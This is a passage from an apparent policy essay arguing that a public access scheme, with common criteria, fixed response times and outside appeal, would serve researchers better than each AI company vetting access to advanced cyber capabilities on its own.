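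A company that runs its own access scheme decides who counts as a legitimate researcher, and it may have little reason to admit a critic or a competitor. OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. A public scheme could set common criteria, require an answer within a fixed number of days and let researchers appeal to someone outside the company. Every developer could then accept the same verified status, so a university laboratory would not have to apply separately for each new model.
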